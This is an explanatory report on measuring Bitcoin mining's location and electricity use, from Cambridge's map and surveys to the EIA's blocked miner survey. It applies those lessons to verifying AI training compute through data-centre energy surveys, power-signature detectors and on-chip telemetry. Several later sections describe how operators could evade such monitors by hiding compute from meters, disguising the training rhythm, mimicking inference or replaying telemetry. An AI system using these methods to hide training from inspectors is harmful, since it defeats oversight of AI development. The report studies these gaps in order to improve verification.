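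The centre thought that significant underground mining had developed in China, at small, scattered sites using electricity from outside the public grid. Miners may really have shut down and then rebuilt in secret, but the centre doubted that they could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month.

The network's total hash rate makes a sudden comeback look even less likely. A fifth of September's hash rate is about 27 EH/s, but the whole network had grown by only about 15 EH/s since August. If Chinese miners had added all 27 EH/s in that time, miners elsewhere would have lost more than 10 EH/s, yet they were installing machines as fast as they could find space.

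More likely, many Chinese miners never stopped. They could have connected through foreign relays during the most intense part of the crackdown, then returned to direct connections when the danger seemed to have passed. If so, the zeros for July and August were false, and some of the hash rate that the map attributed to other countries in those months was in China. The ban still had a large effect, because relays can't explain why the network's total hash rate fell by almost half.

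A third possibility is that the sample exaggerated the return. If foreign miners had left the participating pools for others while Chinese miners stayed, China's share of the sample would have risen even with no new machines there. The pools also sorted their own data by country, and the centre could not inspect the underlying addresses. These problems make the exact share doubtful, but they don't explain why Chinese addresses disappeared for two months and then returned in such numbers. After a ban, few miners outside China would have had a reason to pretend to be there.

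A country's share on the map can also rise just because another country drops out. If China had 40% of the network and another country had 20%, the other country's share would rise to 33% if all the Chinese miners switched off, even if its own miners bought no machines. Much of the American rise on the map was real, since American companies took in machines from China, but a change in share does not show how much hash rate a country gained. In October 2021 the centre added a chart of each country's hash rate in EH/s, which avoids this problem.

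The ban did not affect anyone's ability to measure the network's total hash rate, because miners who hid behind a relay still had to publish their blocks to be paid. Their locations appeared only in pools' connection logs, and miners could falsify those locations at almost no cost. When miners have something to hide, an observer can therefore trust measurements of total hash rate much more than evidence of location.

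Location matters because laws apply to particular places. Chinese officials could see from the blockchain that a great deal of mining had stopped somewhere, but not how much continued in China. Cambridge's map showed none there, which was probably wrong. An agreement to limit AI training in particular countries would face the same difficulty if its inspectors knew only the world's total computing or relied on internet addresses to locate it.

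The centre has published no map data for the period after January 2022 and now describes the map as a historical record, but others still use it. The U.S. Energy Information Administration assumed in 2024 that the US share was still about 38%, and an April 2026 Congressional Research Service report cited the shares for December 2021.

### Asking the miners

Between June and September 2024, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed mining companies directly. It recruited them through the Bitcoin Mining Council, an industry group, and through social media and messaging apps, and it checked each company against public registers. Of the 97 companies that registered, 49 completed the survey. Those 49 together ran 268 EH/s, or 48% of the network's hash rate at the end of June 2024.

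The survey had better coverage than the map ever did, and the companies could say exactly where their machines were. They reported 75.4% of their mining in the United States, 7.1% in Canada and 3.4% in Paraguay. But the centre warns that American companies were much more willing to answer than others. Russia's share was only 2.3%, although there is evidence of far more mining there, and the centre received no data from China. Reports disagree on whether China still has a meaningful share of the world's mining. A survey can't settle this, because illegal miners have good reason not to answer.

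The survey still gives a useful minimum for the United States. Respondents account for 48% of the network, and 75.4% of that share is in the United States, so their American sites alone make up about 36% of the network. The centre mentions another estimate that puts the whole US share at 36%. Both figures could be right only if practically no company outside the survey mined in the United States, so the true share was probably higher. It could have been at most 88%, if every miner who did not take part was American.

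The respondents also reported their machines' efficiency, which ranged from 18.0 to 71.4 J/TH across companies and averaged 28.2 J/TH when weighted by hash rate. At that average, the whole network would use 138.2 TWh a year; the index's estimate for the same date was 137.4 TWh. The centre takes the close match as a sign that outsiders can estimate the electricity use of a decentralised industry fairly well.

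The match is partly a coincidence, because two differences between the estimates almost cancel out. The survey estimate multiplies the hash rate by the machines' own consumption and adds nothing for cooling, while the index adds 10%. But the index also assumed more efficient machines, at 25.3 J/TH. With the same 10% for overhead, the survey estimate would be 152 TWh, or 11% above the index. The two methods still agree reasonably well, and much more closely than the index's own bounds would suggest.

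Both figures depend on guesses about miners who did not answer the survey. The survey found that large companies tend to have newer machines, and the small or hidden operators missing from it may well have older ones. If the other 52% of the network averaged 35 J/TH, the whole network would average 31.7 J/TH and use another 13% more electricity.

The centre has since carried out a second survey, which covered a little more than half of the hash rate. Alexander Neumueller presented preliminary results in 2026, including the estimate of miners' electricity use, 190 TWh, up 38% in 18 months. The share of electricity from low-carbon sources rose from 52.4% to 59.4%, and hydropower overtook natural gas as the largest source. But The Energy Mag reports that the new survey also reached more miners in Ethiopia, which has a large new hydroelectric dam. Some of those miners may already have been running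 in 2024 but were not included in the first survey, so the change in the figures reflects both a real shift towards hydropower and a change in who answered.

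## The US energy surveys of Bitcoin miners and of data centres

Cambridge's surveys covered only the miners who chose to answer, but a government can compel answers. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US federal agency for energy statistics, ordered mining companies to report their electricity use every month. It dropped the order within weeks, after miners sued. In 2026 the agency turned to surveying data centres, which include the buildings where companies train and run AI models.

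The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) could read the network's hash rate from the blockchain like anyone else, but the hash rate is a world total, and a grid operator has to match supply and demand in one region at each moment. By the start of 2024, the Texas grid operator had requests to connect 41 GW of new mining, according to EIA, more than twice Cambridge's estimate of the entire network's power demand at the time. Only 9 GW of it had reached the stage of an approved planning study, and planners could not tell from the blockchain how much of the rest was serious. In letters of 2022 and 2023, several members of Congress who were also worried about electricity prices and emissions called for a "mandatory disclosure regime" for miners.

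### Two estimates of American mining

In February 2024 the U.S. Energy Information Administration published two estimates of how much electricity American miners used. One works down from Cambridge's figures for the world. For 2023, Cambridge's index put the network's use at between 67 and 240 TWh, with a best guess of 120 TWh. EIA multiplied both ends by the 38% US share from Cambridge's last map:

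67 × 0.38 ≈ 25 TWh

240 × 0.38 ≈ 91 TWh

This is 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity use in 2023. The best guess would give 46 TWh, or 1.2%. The range is too narrow because it treats the 38% as exact. With the map's extremes of 12% and 79%, the best guess alone gives 14 to 95 TWh.

The other estimate adds up individual sites. EIA's staff searched trade publications, company accounts, news stories and miners' replies to members of Congress, and found 137 mining sites. For 101 of them they could also find the maximum power the site might draw, which came to 10,275 MW in all. If the sites ran at 80% of that maximum on average:

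10,275 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 72 million MWh, or 72 TWh

EIA rounds this to about 70 TWh. It based the 80% on what a few sites had told it and acknowledges that it lacks the data for a well-sourced figure. At 50%, the total would be 45 TWh. The sum also leaves out the 36 sites of unknown capacity. If their average size matched that of the others, the total at 80% would be 98 TWh, though sites with so little news coverage are probably smaller.

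Much of the gap between the 72 TWh from EIA's list of sites and the 46 TWh from Cambridge's best guess comes from their dates. The 46 TWh covers all of 2023, while EIA was still adding sites to its list in January 2024, after the network had grown. At the end of that month, 38% of Cambridge's 19.0 GW was 7.2 GW, and the sites on EIA's list would draw 8.2 GW at 80% of capacity. The two estimates match fairly well given how many guesses each method involves, although both sets of guesses could be wrong in the same direction.

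Neither estimate was much use to a grid planner. EIA had both a location and a capacity for only 52 sites, in 21 states. Its regular statistics showed mining clearly only where miners had moved in beside a power plant and bought its output directly. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation and the share of it used on site both rose sharply from 2021. A miner who buys from an ordinary utility does not stand out in these statistics among millions of other customers. EIA also could not draw up a representative sample of miners, because they move in search of cheap power, often with their machines in shipping containers.

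### The emergency survey and the lawsuit

EIA's remedy was a new form, EIA-862, which mining companies would have to fill in every month from February to July 2024. They would have to report each mine's location, electricity supplier, electricity use and maximum power draw, as well as details of its machines, including their number and combined hash rate. EIA could then have compared the sum of the reported hash rates with the total estimated from the blockchain, a check that few surveys have. An implausible share would have shown that something was wrong with the responses.

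The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. Normally the agency must first publish its plan and give the public 60 days to comment. The whole process takes months (Congressional Research Service, 2026). EIA asked for emergency clearance instead and got it on 26 January 2024. It argued that Bitcoin's price had risen by about half in three months, which would encourage more mining, and that a cold snap was already straining the grid.

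Riot Platforms, a large mining company with a site in Texas, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued in a federal court in Texas on 22 February. They mainly argued that there was no emergency. The rules allow an agency to skip the comment period only in narrow circumstances, such as when waiting is likely to harm the public or something unforeseen has happened. Miners had been moving to the United States since 2021, and Bitcoin's price had jumped many times before. The plaintiffs also said that they would bear costs they could never recover, risk penalties if they refused, and have to hand over confidential business information.

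The judge blocked the survey the next day with a temporary order, finding that EIA's reasons probably fell far short of an emergency. The two sides settled at the start of March. EIA ended the collection and agreed to destroy any answers it had received.

The court found that EIA had probably been wrong to rush the survey, but it did not decide whether the agency may ask miners such questions. The settlement allowed EIA to try again through the ordinary process, with a new notice and a full comment period. EIA has published no results from a second attempt, and its page on mining still shows the February 2024 estimates.

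### From miners to data centres

The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, expected them to be surveyed next. American data centres use more electricity than Bitcoin miners. They used about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). This figure comes from a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and excludes cryptocurrency mining. The laboratory expects the share to reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the forecast is. Maksimov (2026), in *Information Is Power*, argues that demand is growing faster than planners can track it. In May 2026 the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid issued its rarest level of alert over the way data centres draw power.

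This time EIA began with three voluntary pilot studies, announced on 25 March 2026 (EIA, 2026). The plan was for online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA had identified 196 companies with data centres in those places and asked each to report on at least one data centre. A company with ten sites could report on only one, so the answers cannot be added up to a regional total, but they can show which questions companies are able to answer.

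In a letter sent the same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley urged EIA to go further and make annual reporting compulsory. Seven technology companies had just pledged to pay for the new power supplies they needed, and the senators argued that nobody had the data to hold them to that pledge, according to Senator Warren's office (2026).

In a reply to Warren on 9 April, EIA (2026) said it planned a compulsory national survey, but only after the pilots and a public comment period. It called the pilots a necessary step under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law that had caused it problems in 2024. A second round would cover at least three more states, and both rounds were to finish by 30 September. The topics included annual electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, cooling, power usage effectiveness and "server metrics". Each company would get only some of the questions, to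 save it work. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results by late November.

EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026, when it published a notice for Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey. The form would go to every US data centre whose computing equipment is designed to draw at least 1 MW. Groups of buildings that share power and cooling would also have to be reported, according to a Taiwanese news story, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year and would publish only totals. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and EIA intends to run the survey later that year, asking about 2026.

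Whether companies will have to answer is not yet certain. EIA told Warren in April that the survey would be compulsory, but, as Voltgrid News points out, the November notice includes neither that requirement nor the questions. A voluntary survey would have the same weakness as Cambridge's survey of miners.

### Asking the electricity suppliers

Congress has meanwhile created a second way to collect data on data centres' electricity use. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which changes how the government approves energy projects, also requires utilities to list the electricity they sell to data centres separately, according to a fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Utilities will report the figures on Form 861, which they already use to report their sales to EIA each year, according to 商傳媒. Most of the debate over the act was about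 who pays for new power lines. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026. The president signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

The utilities' form may be the more valuable of the two for anyone who doubts operators' own figures. A utility bills from a meter at the site and has little reason to help a customer understate its use. EIA could compare the utilities' sales with what data centres report on Form EIA-872, much as it might once have compared miners' hash rates with the blockchain. But some data centres generate their own power, which wouldn't appear in the utilities' sales. EIA would have to get that part from the operators, which is presumably why it asked about on-site generation in the pilots.

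The act's cost rules apply to cryptocurrency mines as well as AI data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). If the reporting rules use the same definition, federal statistics will begin to include miners almost three years after their lawsuit. However, the statistics might combine miners and AI data centres in one total, and a mine that converted to AI work would then not change that total.

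Regulators are also asking for named sites. 商傳媒 reports that utilities in the region of PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, will have to enter every customer that draws 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. Such a register would reveal much more than a national total about where frontier training could take place, provided that someone outside the grid's management is allowed to read it.

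### The European version

The European Union already has a compulsory survey. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report every year, unless the site serves only defence or civil protection. The first reports were due in September 2024. Operators report their electricity and water use, the waste heat they reuse and the share of their energy that is renewable. They also report their server and storage capacity, so the survey covers computing to some extent as well as energy.

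In the first round, fewer than half of the data centres legally required to report did so. The European Commission publishes the reporting data centres' total electricity use for each country and for the Union, but keeps the answers for individual sites confidential.

### Burden and trade secrets

Companies object to these surveys on two grounds, both of which the miners raised in court in 2024. The first is the work involved. EIA estimates that Form EIA-872 will take data centres a total of 12,200 hours a year and cost them $1,158,268, or 8.7 hours and $827 per response. The true figures may be higher, since companies must first work out what the questions mean. But the smallest data centre in the survey, running at full capacity, would spend about $438,000 a year on electricity even at five cents per kilowatt-hour. If the form took ten times as long as EIA expects, it would still cost less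 than 2% of that. A monthly form like the miners' would take more work.

The objection about secrecy is stronger. Electricity is a miner's largest running cost, so a rival that knew a mine's consumption and supplier could work out a good deal about its profits. The power use of an AI company's site limits how much computing it can do, and a sudden rise may reveal a new cluster months before the company announces it. But much of the information is already public. EIA found the capacity of 101 mines without compelling anyone to report it, partly from what the companies had told their investors.

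EIA's main answer is that it would keep the data confidential under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which lets officials use the responses only for statistics and makes it a crime to reveal an individual company's responses. This is reasonable for grid planning, since companies are more likely to respond truthfully if their responses can't be used against them. But it makes the data nearly useless for enforcing a limit on AI training, because the law also forbids officials to pass a company's responses to a regulator for use against it.

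### What the figures would show about training

Suppose that confidentiality were no obstacle, and an inspector could read the form for one site. It gives the year's electricity as 876 GWh, which is a constant 100 MW, and the power usage effectiveness as 1.25. The computers therefore drew 80 MW. If they were all H100 chips, and each needed 1.3 kW including its share of the server, the site had about 61,500 of them. At 40% utilisation, their computing for the year was:

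61,500 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The inspector could use a site's electricity consumption to set a rough upper limit on how many operations it could have run. Chips that did twice as many operations for the same electricity would double that limit, so the inspector would also need to know which chips the site had. EIA's pilots included questions about servers, but it is unclear whether the final form will keep them.

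The site's annual electricity use sets a ceiling on its computation, but the figure isn't split by job or model and doesn't show what the chips were doing. The site could have trained one model with 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP or 77 models with 10^25 FLOP each, or it could have spent the whole year answering customers' questions. The figure would also arrive too late to catch a run in progress. The site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks, but if the run began in January 2027, the company wouldn't report the electricity until 2028.

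Even a very large training run would not be noticeable in the totals that EIA plans to publish. On these assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 0.11 TWh, less than 0.1% of the electricity that US data centres used in 2023. The national total could be wrong by ten times that amount without anyone realising.

The survey would do better at coverage. A site just under the 1 MW threshold could hold about 770 H100s, which would need more than a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days without appearing in the survey, a developer would have to train one model across 38 such sites. So if answers are compulsory and operators comply, EIA will have a nearly complete list of the American buildings where large training runs could take place. An inspector would need such a list before visiting any of them, and no one can compile a similar list of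 Bitcoin mining sites from the blockchain.

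## Mining sites converted to AI, and why their computing stops being visible

Mining sites have large connections to the power grid, which many AI developers are short of. Engineers at Meta write in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) that electricity has overtaken chip supply as the main limit on AI data centres. In 2025 and 2026, several mining companies removed their machines and rented the space and power to AI companies. The mining at those sites counted towards Bitcoin's public hash rate, but no public total includes the AI computing that replaced it.

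Core Scientific, an American mining company, has almost finished switching from Bitcoin mining to colocation, the business of renting buildings, power and cooling to customers who bring their own computers. In the third quarter of 2025, it earned $57.4 million of its $81.1 million revenue by mining for itself and $8.7 million by hosting other miners' machines, according to its results for that quarter. That left about $15 million from colocation. A year later, colocation brought in $215.4 million, and customers were paying for 485 MW, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Colocation then made up 92% of revenue, and the company expected to stop mining by the end of 2026, according to *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026* (Chowdhary, 2026).

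In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Core Scientific described a contract to supply about 590 MW by early 2027 to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. About 350 MW of this was running at the time. In July 2026, Core Scientific (2026) announced 15-year agreements with the chip maker AMD for another 530 MW.

Other miners are at earlier stages. Hut 8 has signed AI contracts worth $26.6 billion, and TeraWulf has also made large agreements, according to the news report *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). MARA Holdings still mines, and produced slightly more bitcoin per day in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It is preparing two data centre leases, which its managers admit could slip into 2027 (24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026)).

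Investors can track the dollars and megawatts involved in these conversions, at least for publicly traded companies. But Core Scientific bills its customers for capacity, so its accounts would look the same whether a customer's chips were training a model, running one or idle.

### The fall in hash rate in 2026

While these companies were converting, Bitcoin's difficulty fell 19.9%, from its peak of 155.97 trillion in early November 2025 to 124.93 trillion in June 2026. This corresponds to a fall in hash rate from 1,116 to 894 EH/s. Since miners began using dedicated chips, only China's ban in 2021 and a slump in 2018 have caused deeper falls in difficulty. (*Bitcoin mining capitulation* gives the 19.9% figure for late July, but by then the difficulty had risen slightly, to 19.1% below the peak.)

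Most of the lost hash rate came back in the autumn. The table gives the average hash rate over the period before each reset, calculated from the new difficulty. The July difficulty and price come from *Bitcoin mining capitulation*, and the later figures come from BTC Mining Markets.

| Reset in 2026 | Difficulty (trillion) | Average hash rate (EH/s) | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | 126.23 | 904 | $63,100 (on 31 July) |
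| 29 October | 148.4 | 1,062 | $81,287 |
| 14 November | 134.82 | 965 | $64,115 |
| 27 November | 145.09 | 1,039 | $59,864 |

Conversions to AI would have to be enormous to explain the whole fall in hash rate. If the missing 222 EH/s came from machines that needed 20 J/TH at a PUE of 1.10, they would have drawn 4.9 GW. That is ten times the capacity Core Scientific was renting out in the autumn of 2026, some of which it had converted before the peak. Miners tend to switch off older, less efficient machines first, which would make the figure higher.

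The bitcoin price could explain a fall of this size even if no mining sites had converted to AI. At the end of July the price was 47% lower than a year before, and CoinShares, an investment firm, had estimated in March that 15% to 20% of the world's mining machines were running at a loss. But in late November the hash rate was 15% higher than at the end of July, even though the bitcoin price was 5% lower. New machines or cheaper electricity may explain the rise.

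The two causes are also hard to separate in principle. A miner with a 15-year offer from an AI company may leave during a slump, when it might have kept mining and hoped for better prices if the alternative were to leave its building empty. A miner that leaves can also sell its machines to someone with cheaper power, so a site can convert to AI while the hash rate hardly changes. The blockchain shows only the total hash rate, not why it changed, so nobody can calculate from it how much of a change AI caused.

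### A 100 MW site before and after

Suppose a miner has a 100 MW site, with machines that need 20 J/TH and a PUE of 1.10. Its hash rate is:

100 × 10^6 W / (20 J/TH × 1.10) ≈ 4.5 × 10^6 TH/s, or 4.5 EH/s

In late November 2026 this was 0.4% of the network, enough to find about nine of the 2,016 blocks in a difficulty period. If the site shut down, nobody would notice from the estimated total, because luck alone makes that estimate uncertain by about 23 EH/s. If the site mined through a pool, the nine blocks wouldn't identify it either. The blockchain therefore never made this site visible, but it did include the site's work in a total that anyone could trust.

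Now the miner replaces its machines with AI chips. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that 150 MW is enough for 108,000 H100s with their network and cooling, which is 72,000 for 100 MW. (The survey example in the previous section assumed more overhead and fitted in 61,500.) At 40% utilisation they could train at:

72,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 41 days. Newer chips would shorten this. Meta's own 150 MW site holds 83,000 Nvidia GB200s, or about 55,000 per 100 MW, and Meta projects that each has 2.4 times the training performance of an H100. With those chips, the same run would take about 22 days.

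The site might also do no training, because its tenant uses every chip to run models for customers. Its annual electricity use could be about the same in all these cases as it was when the site was mining. The site no longer adds its small share to the public hash rate, and an outsider cannot tell whether it has trained one of the world's largest models.

### Why training leaves no public record

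Miners show their work to the whole network because that is how they get paid. An AI developer's customers pay for answers and do not need to know how much computing went into the model. Rivals would like to know, which gives the developer a reason to keep the figure secret. Governments could change these incentives by fining companies that do not report, but companies could still report false numbers. Bitcoin's payments produce reliable evidence because a miner who submits a false proof gets nothing.

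Every node enforces that rule by rejecting blocks that break it. Training has no equivalent, since a model works equally well whether or not anyone approved the run that produced it. A government could try to create one by banning the sale of models unless an inspector had confirmed their training compute. The threat would be serious for a company that depends on selling access to its models, but much weaker for one that kept its best model in-house for research or could sell it in another country.

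Inspectors would still need a way to confirm the figure. A node checks a winning hash by computing it once, whereas repeating a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the 100 MW site for another 41 days. An inspector could instead repeat a small random sample of the work, as Shavit proposes. One per cent of the run would take the site about ten hours. Access is a bigger obstacle. A block contains everything needed to check its proof of work, but to repeat part of a training run an inspector needs the data and weight snapshots, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. The finished model can't confirm the figure either, because its abilities depend on the developer's algorithms as well as on computing.

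Someone without that access would have trouble working out the number of operations from the site's electricity use, because AI chips do many kinds of arithmetic at different speeds. Nvidia's A100, for example, has a peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second in one common number format and 624 trillion in another, 32 times as many. In mining, every machine computes the same function, and the blockchain gives the number of hashes without any knowledge of the hardware.

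Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computing an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the values being processed and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all three, so it can run its declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. On A100s, they found a schedule that hid at least 41% of the chip's full capacity, and their worst-case limit was 116%. The limit can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. For example, if declared work takes half the time and hidden work runs twice as fast in the other half, the chip performs as many hidden operations as it could have performed declared ones in the whole period.

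For comparison, the training run in the example used 40% of the chips' capacity. If H100s behaved like A100s and the hidden operations were useful for training, an energy meter alone could miss the whole run. The limit fell to 5.9% in the case most favourable to the inspector, who knew the chip's settings and could rerun the declared work. But the inspector would then need the developer's data again.

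Even an exact count of operations would not show what they were for. A Bitcoin mining machine can only mine, but an H100 can switch between training a model and running inference within a day. Scher and Thiergart list number format among the signs that might distinguish training from inference, but they regard this as speculative.

The last difference is in the structure of the work, which only partly helps to keep training secret. Each hash is an independent guess, so anyone can use the few winning ones as a sample to estimate the total. Training produces no such sample, because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, and nothing from the middle of a run has to leave the site. But miners can scatter their machines over many small sites, as some in China probably did after the ban, whereas the chips in a large training run have to exchange results after every update.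 They therefore work in step, and this pattern shows in their power use.

### The rhythm of training

During each training update, the chips first compute at high power and then exchange results at much lower power. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the computing phase at 55% to 80% of each cycle. When the exchange begins, an H100's power can fall by 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings. Power use during inference is much less regular because customers' requests start and finish at different times and the server regroups them at every step.

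Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a meter on a data centre's main supply could detect this rhythm. Each cycle lasts about a second, but its length drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can track a changing frequency. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

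The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. An annual total like the one EIA plans to collect is useless for this, and many of the records that companies already keep probably are too. The power supplies in Meta's racks report one-second averages, which cut detection to about a third in the simulations. An inspector would have to install a faster meter.

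The same team tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work in each update so widely that no steady beat remained. At its most effective, this hid up to 73% of five-minute windows. A full day of monitoring still caught 87% of such runs, but for about one run in eight the evidence did not build up over time, so longer monitoring would not have helped. With the disguise, a small test model needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality, which would stretch the 41-day run to 78 days. A company in a close race would hate that delay, but one forbidden to train at all might accept it.

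These results come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large site to check them against. The method also detects a regular cycle in power use rather than training itself, so a company that processes questions in large batches overnight might trigger it. A small training run that the rules allowed might also trigger it.

### Measurements at the chip

Instruments closer to the chip can detect more than the rhythm. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200, a more recent Nvidia chip, and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. A classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training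 stood out mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights, which happens because the speed of the chip's memory limits that step.

They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. The fourth disguise trains only a small addition to the model and mixes this with ordinary inference. The classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% with an extra rule that checked for the dip.

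Reading a chip's built-in counters is cheaper than using a probe. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It mislabelled 3% of non-training work as training. If all 72,000 chips at the site were serving customers and the classifier checked each once, it would flag about 2,200, though an inspector could discount alarms that did not occur together. Its accuracy was as low as 43% when training was disguised in the ways hardest to detect. More importantly, the operator controls the software that receives the readings, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones unless the chip itself prevented this.

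*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which the inspector first records the chip doing the work its operator has declared, then raises an alarm at anything that looks different. The inspector therefore does not have to predict how someone might disguise training. On one H200, the system found all 188 training episodes hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

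The weak point is the first recording, which is made on the operator's own chips. The inspector used about 28 minutes of declared work to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to that work, the system missed one of the disguised runs entirely and gave no sign of a problem. An inspector would therefore have to be sure of what the chip was doing during the recording, which is close to the problem the system was meant to solve.

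### Smoothing, and what it leaves

Grid operators want to remove the swings in power that an inspector would look for, since a large site that repeatedly drops most of its load can destabilise the grid, and companies have good reasons to help them. Meta's software runs dummy calculations on the chips whenever the real work pauses. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the swings on a very large training cluster and slowed the work by less than 3%. *EasyRider* proposes batteries in each rack that would spread a sudden change in power draw over thirty seconds or more.

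Sites can also smooth their power draw by mixing inference with training. Power draw drops sharply when all the chips stop training to save a snapshot of the weights. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes scheduling inference jobs for those moments to keep the site's total load steady.

A developer that wanted to hide training could therefore disguise much of it by using a few per cent of its computing to smooth the load, and could truthfully say that the grid needed this. Kimpson and colleagues found in simulation that their detector still worked when the low-power phases were partly filled, and when they were completely filled at the same average power. It is an open question whether the detector would find anything in a load as smooth as Meta's. They did not simulate batteries large enough to flatten the load, but they suggest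 countering them with a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. A closer meter helps less against dummy calculations, because they run on the same chips as the real work.

Smoothing power use does not remove the traffic between chips, however. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting fast connections to groups of, say, 128 chips, with only slow links between groups. Each group could still serve customers, but together they could not carry out a large training run in the usual way. They consider this one of the most effective options if governments needed a system soon, since it uses existing technology. Inspectors would also not need to recognise training, because the slow links would prevent large runs of the usual kind.

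Inspectors could also use devices that log random samples of the data and programs entering and leaving the chips, as described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Baker and colleagues think these devices would be very difficult to fit between individual chips, where data moves at terabytes per second. Between servers, the rate is closer to 100 gigabytes per second and the equipment is easier to modify, but inspectors would not see what happened inside each server.

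Almost all of these methods require someone to install equipment inside the site and make sure nobody tampers with it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Their draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The 100 MW site has 4,500 times that amount, so it would fall under the treaty, but inspectors would first have to find out that its owner had stopped mining.

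## Epoch AI's outside estimates of data centres and training runs

Inspectors can only meter data centres they know about. The research group Epoch AI looks for AI data centres from outside and publishes what it finds, including estimates of each site's power and computing capacity. Its database is the nearest thing AI has to Bitcoin's public hash rate. The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). A year later it covered 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 GW of power for their computers.

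A hash rate measures work that miners have done, while Epoch AI's data centre figures describe what a site's chips could do at full speed. Epoch AI and others also try to estimate how much computing went into individual models. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that such estimates for its own models had usually been too high.

### From satellite images to megawatts

Epoch AI learns of most sites through company announcements, news stories or social media. It also finds some by accident. Its researchers were looking for part of a Meta data centre in the New Albany Business Park when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Sometimes they know only the county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified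 in Indiana.

A data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory from above, so the researchers look for three features together: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

The cooling units also show roughly how much power the site can use. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so an operator needs enough cooling for the chips at full load. The researchers count the units and their fans, measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of each unit, and compare these with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. This gives a capacity per unit, and then:

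IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computers. The overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting. Multiplying IT power by the site's PUE at peak load gives the power of the whole facility. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

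At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

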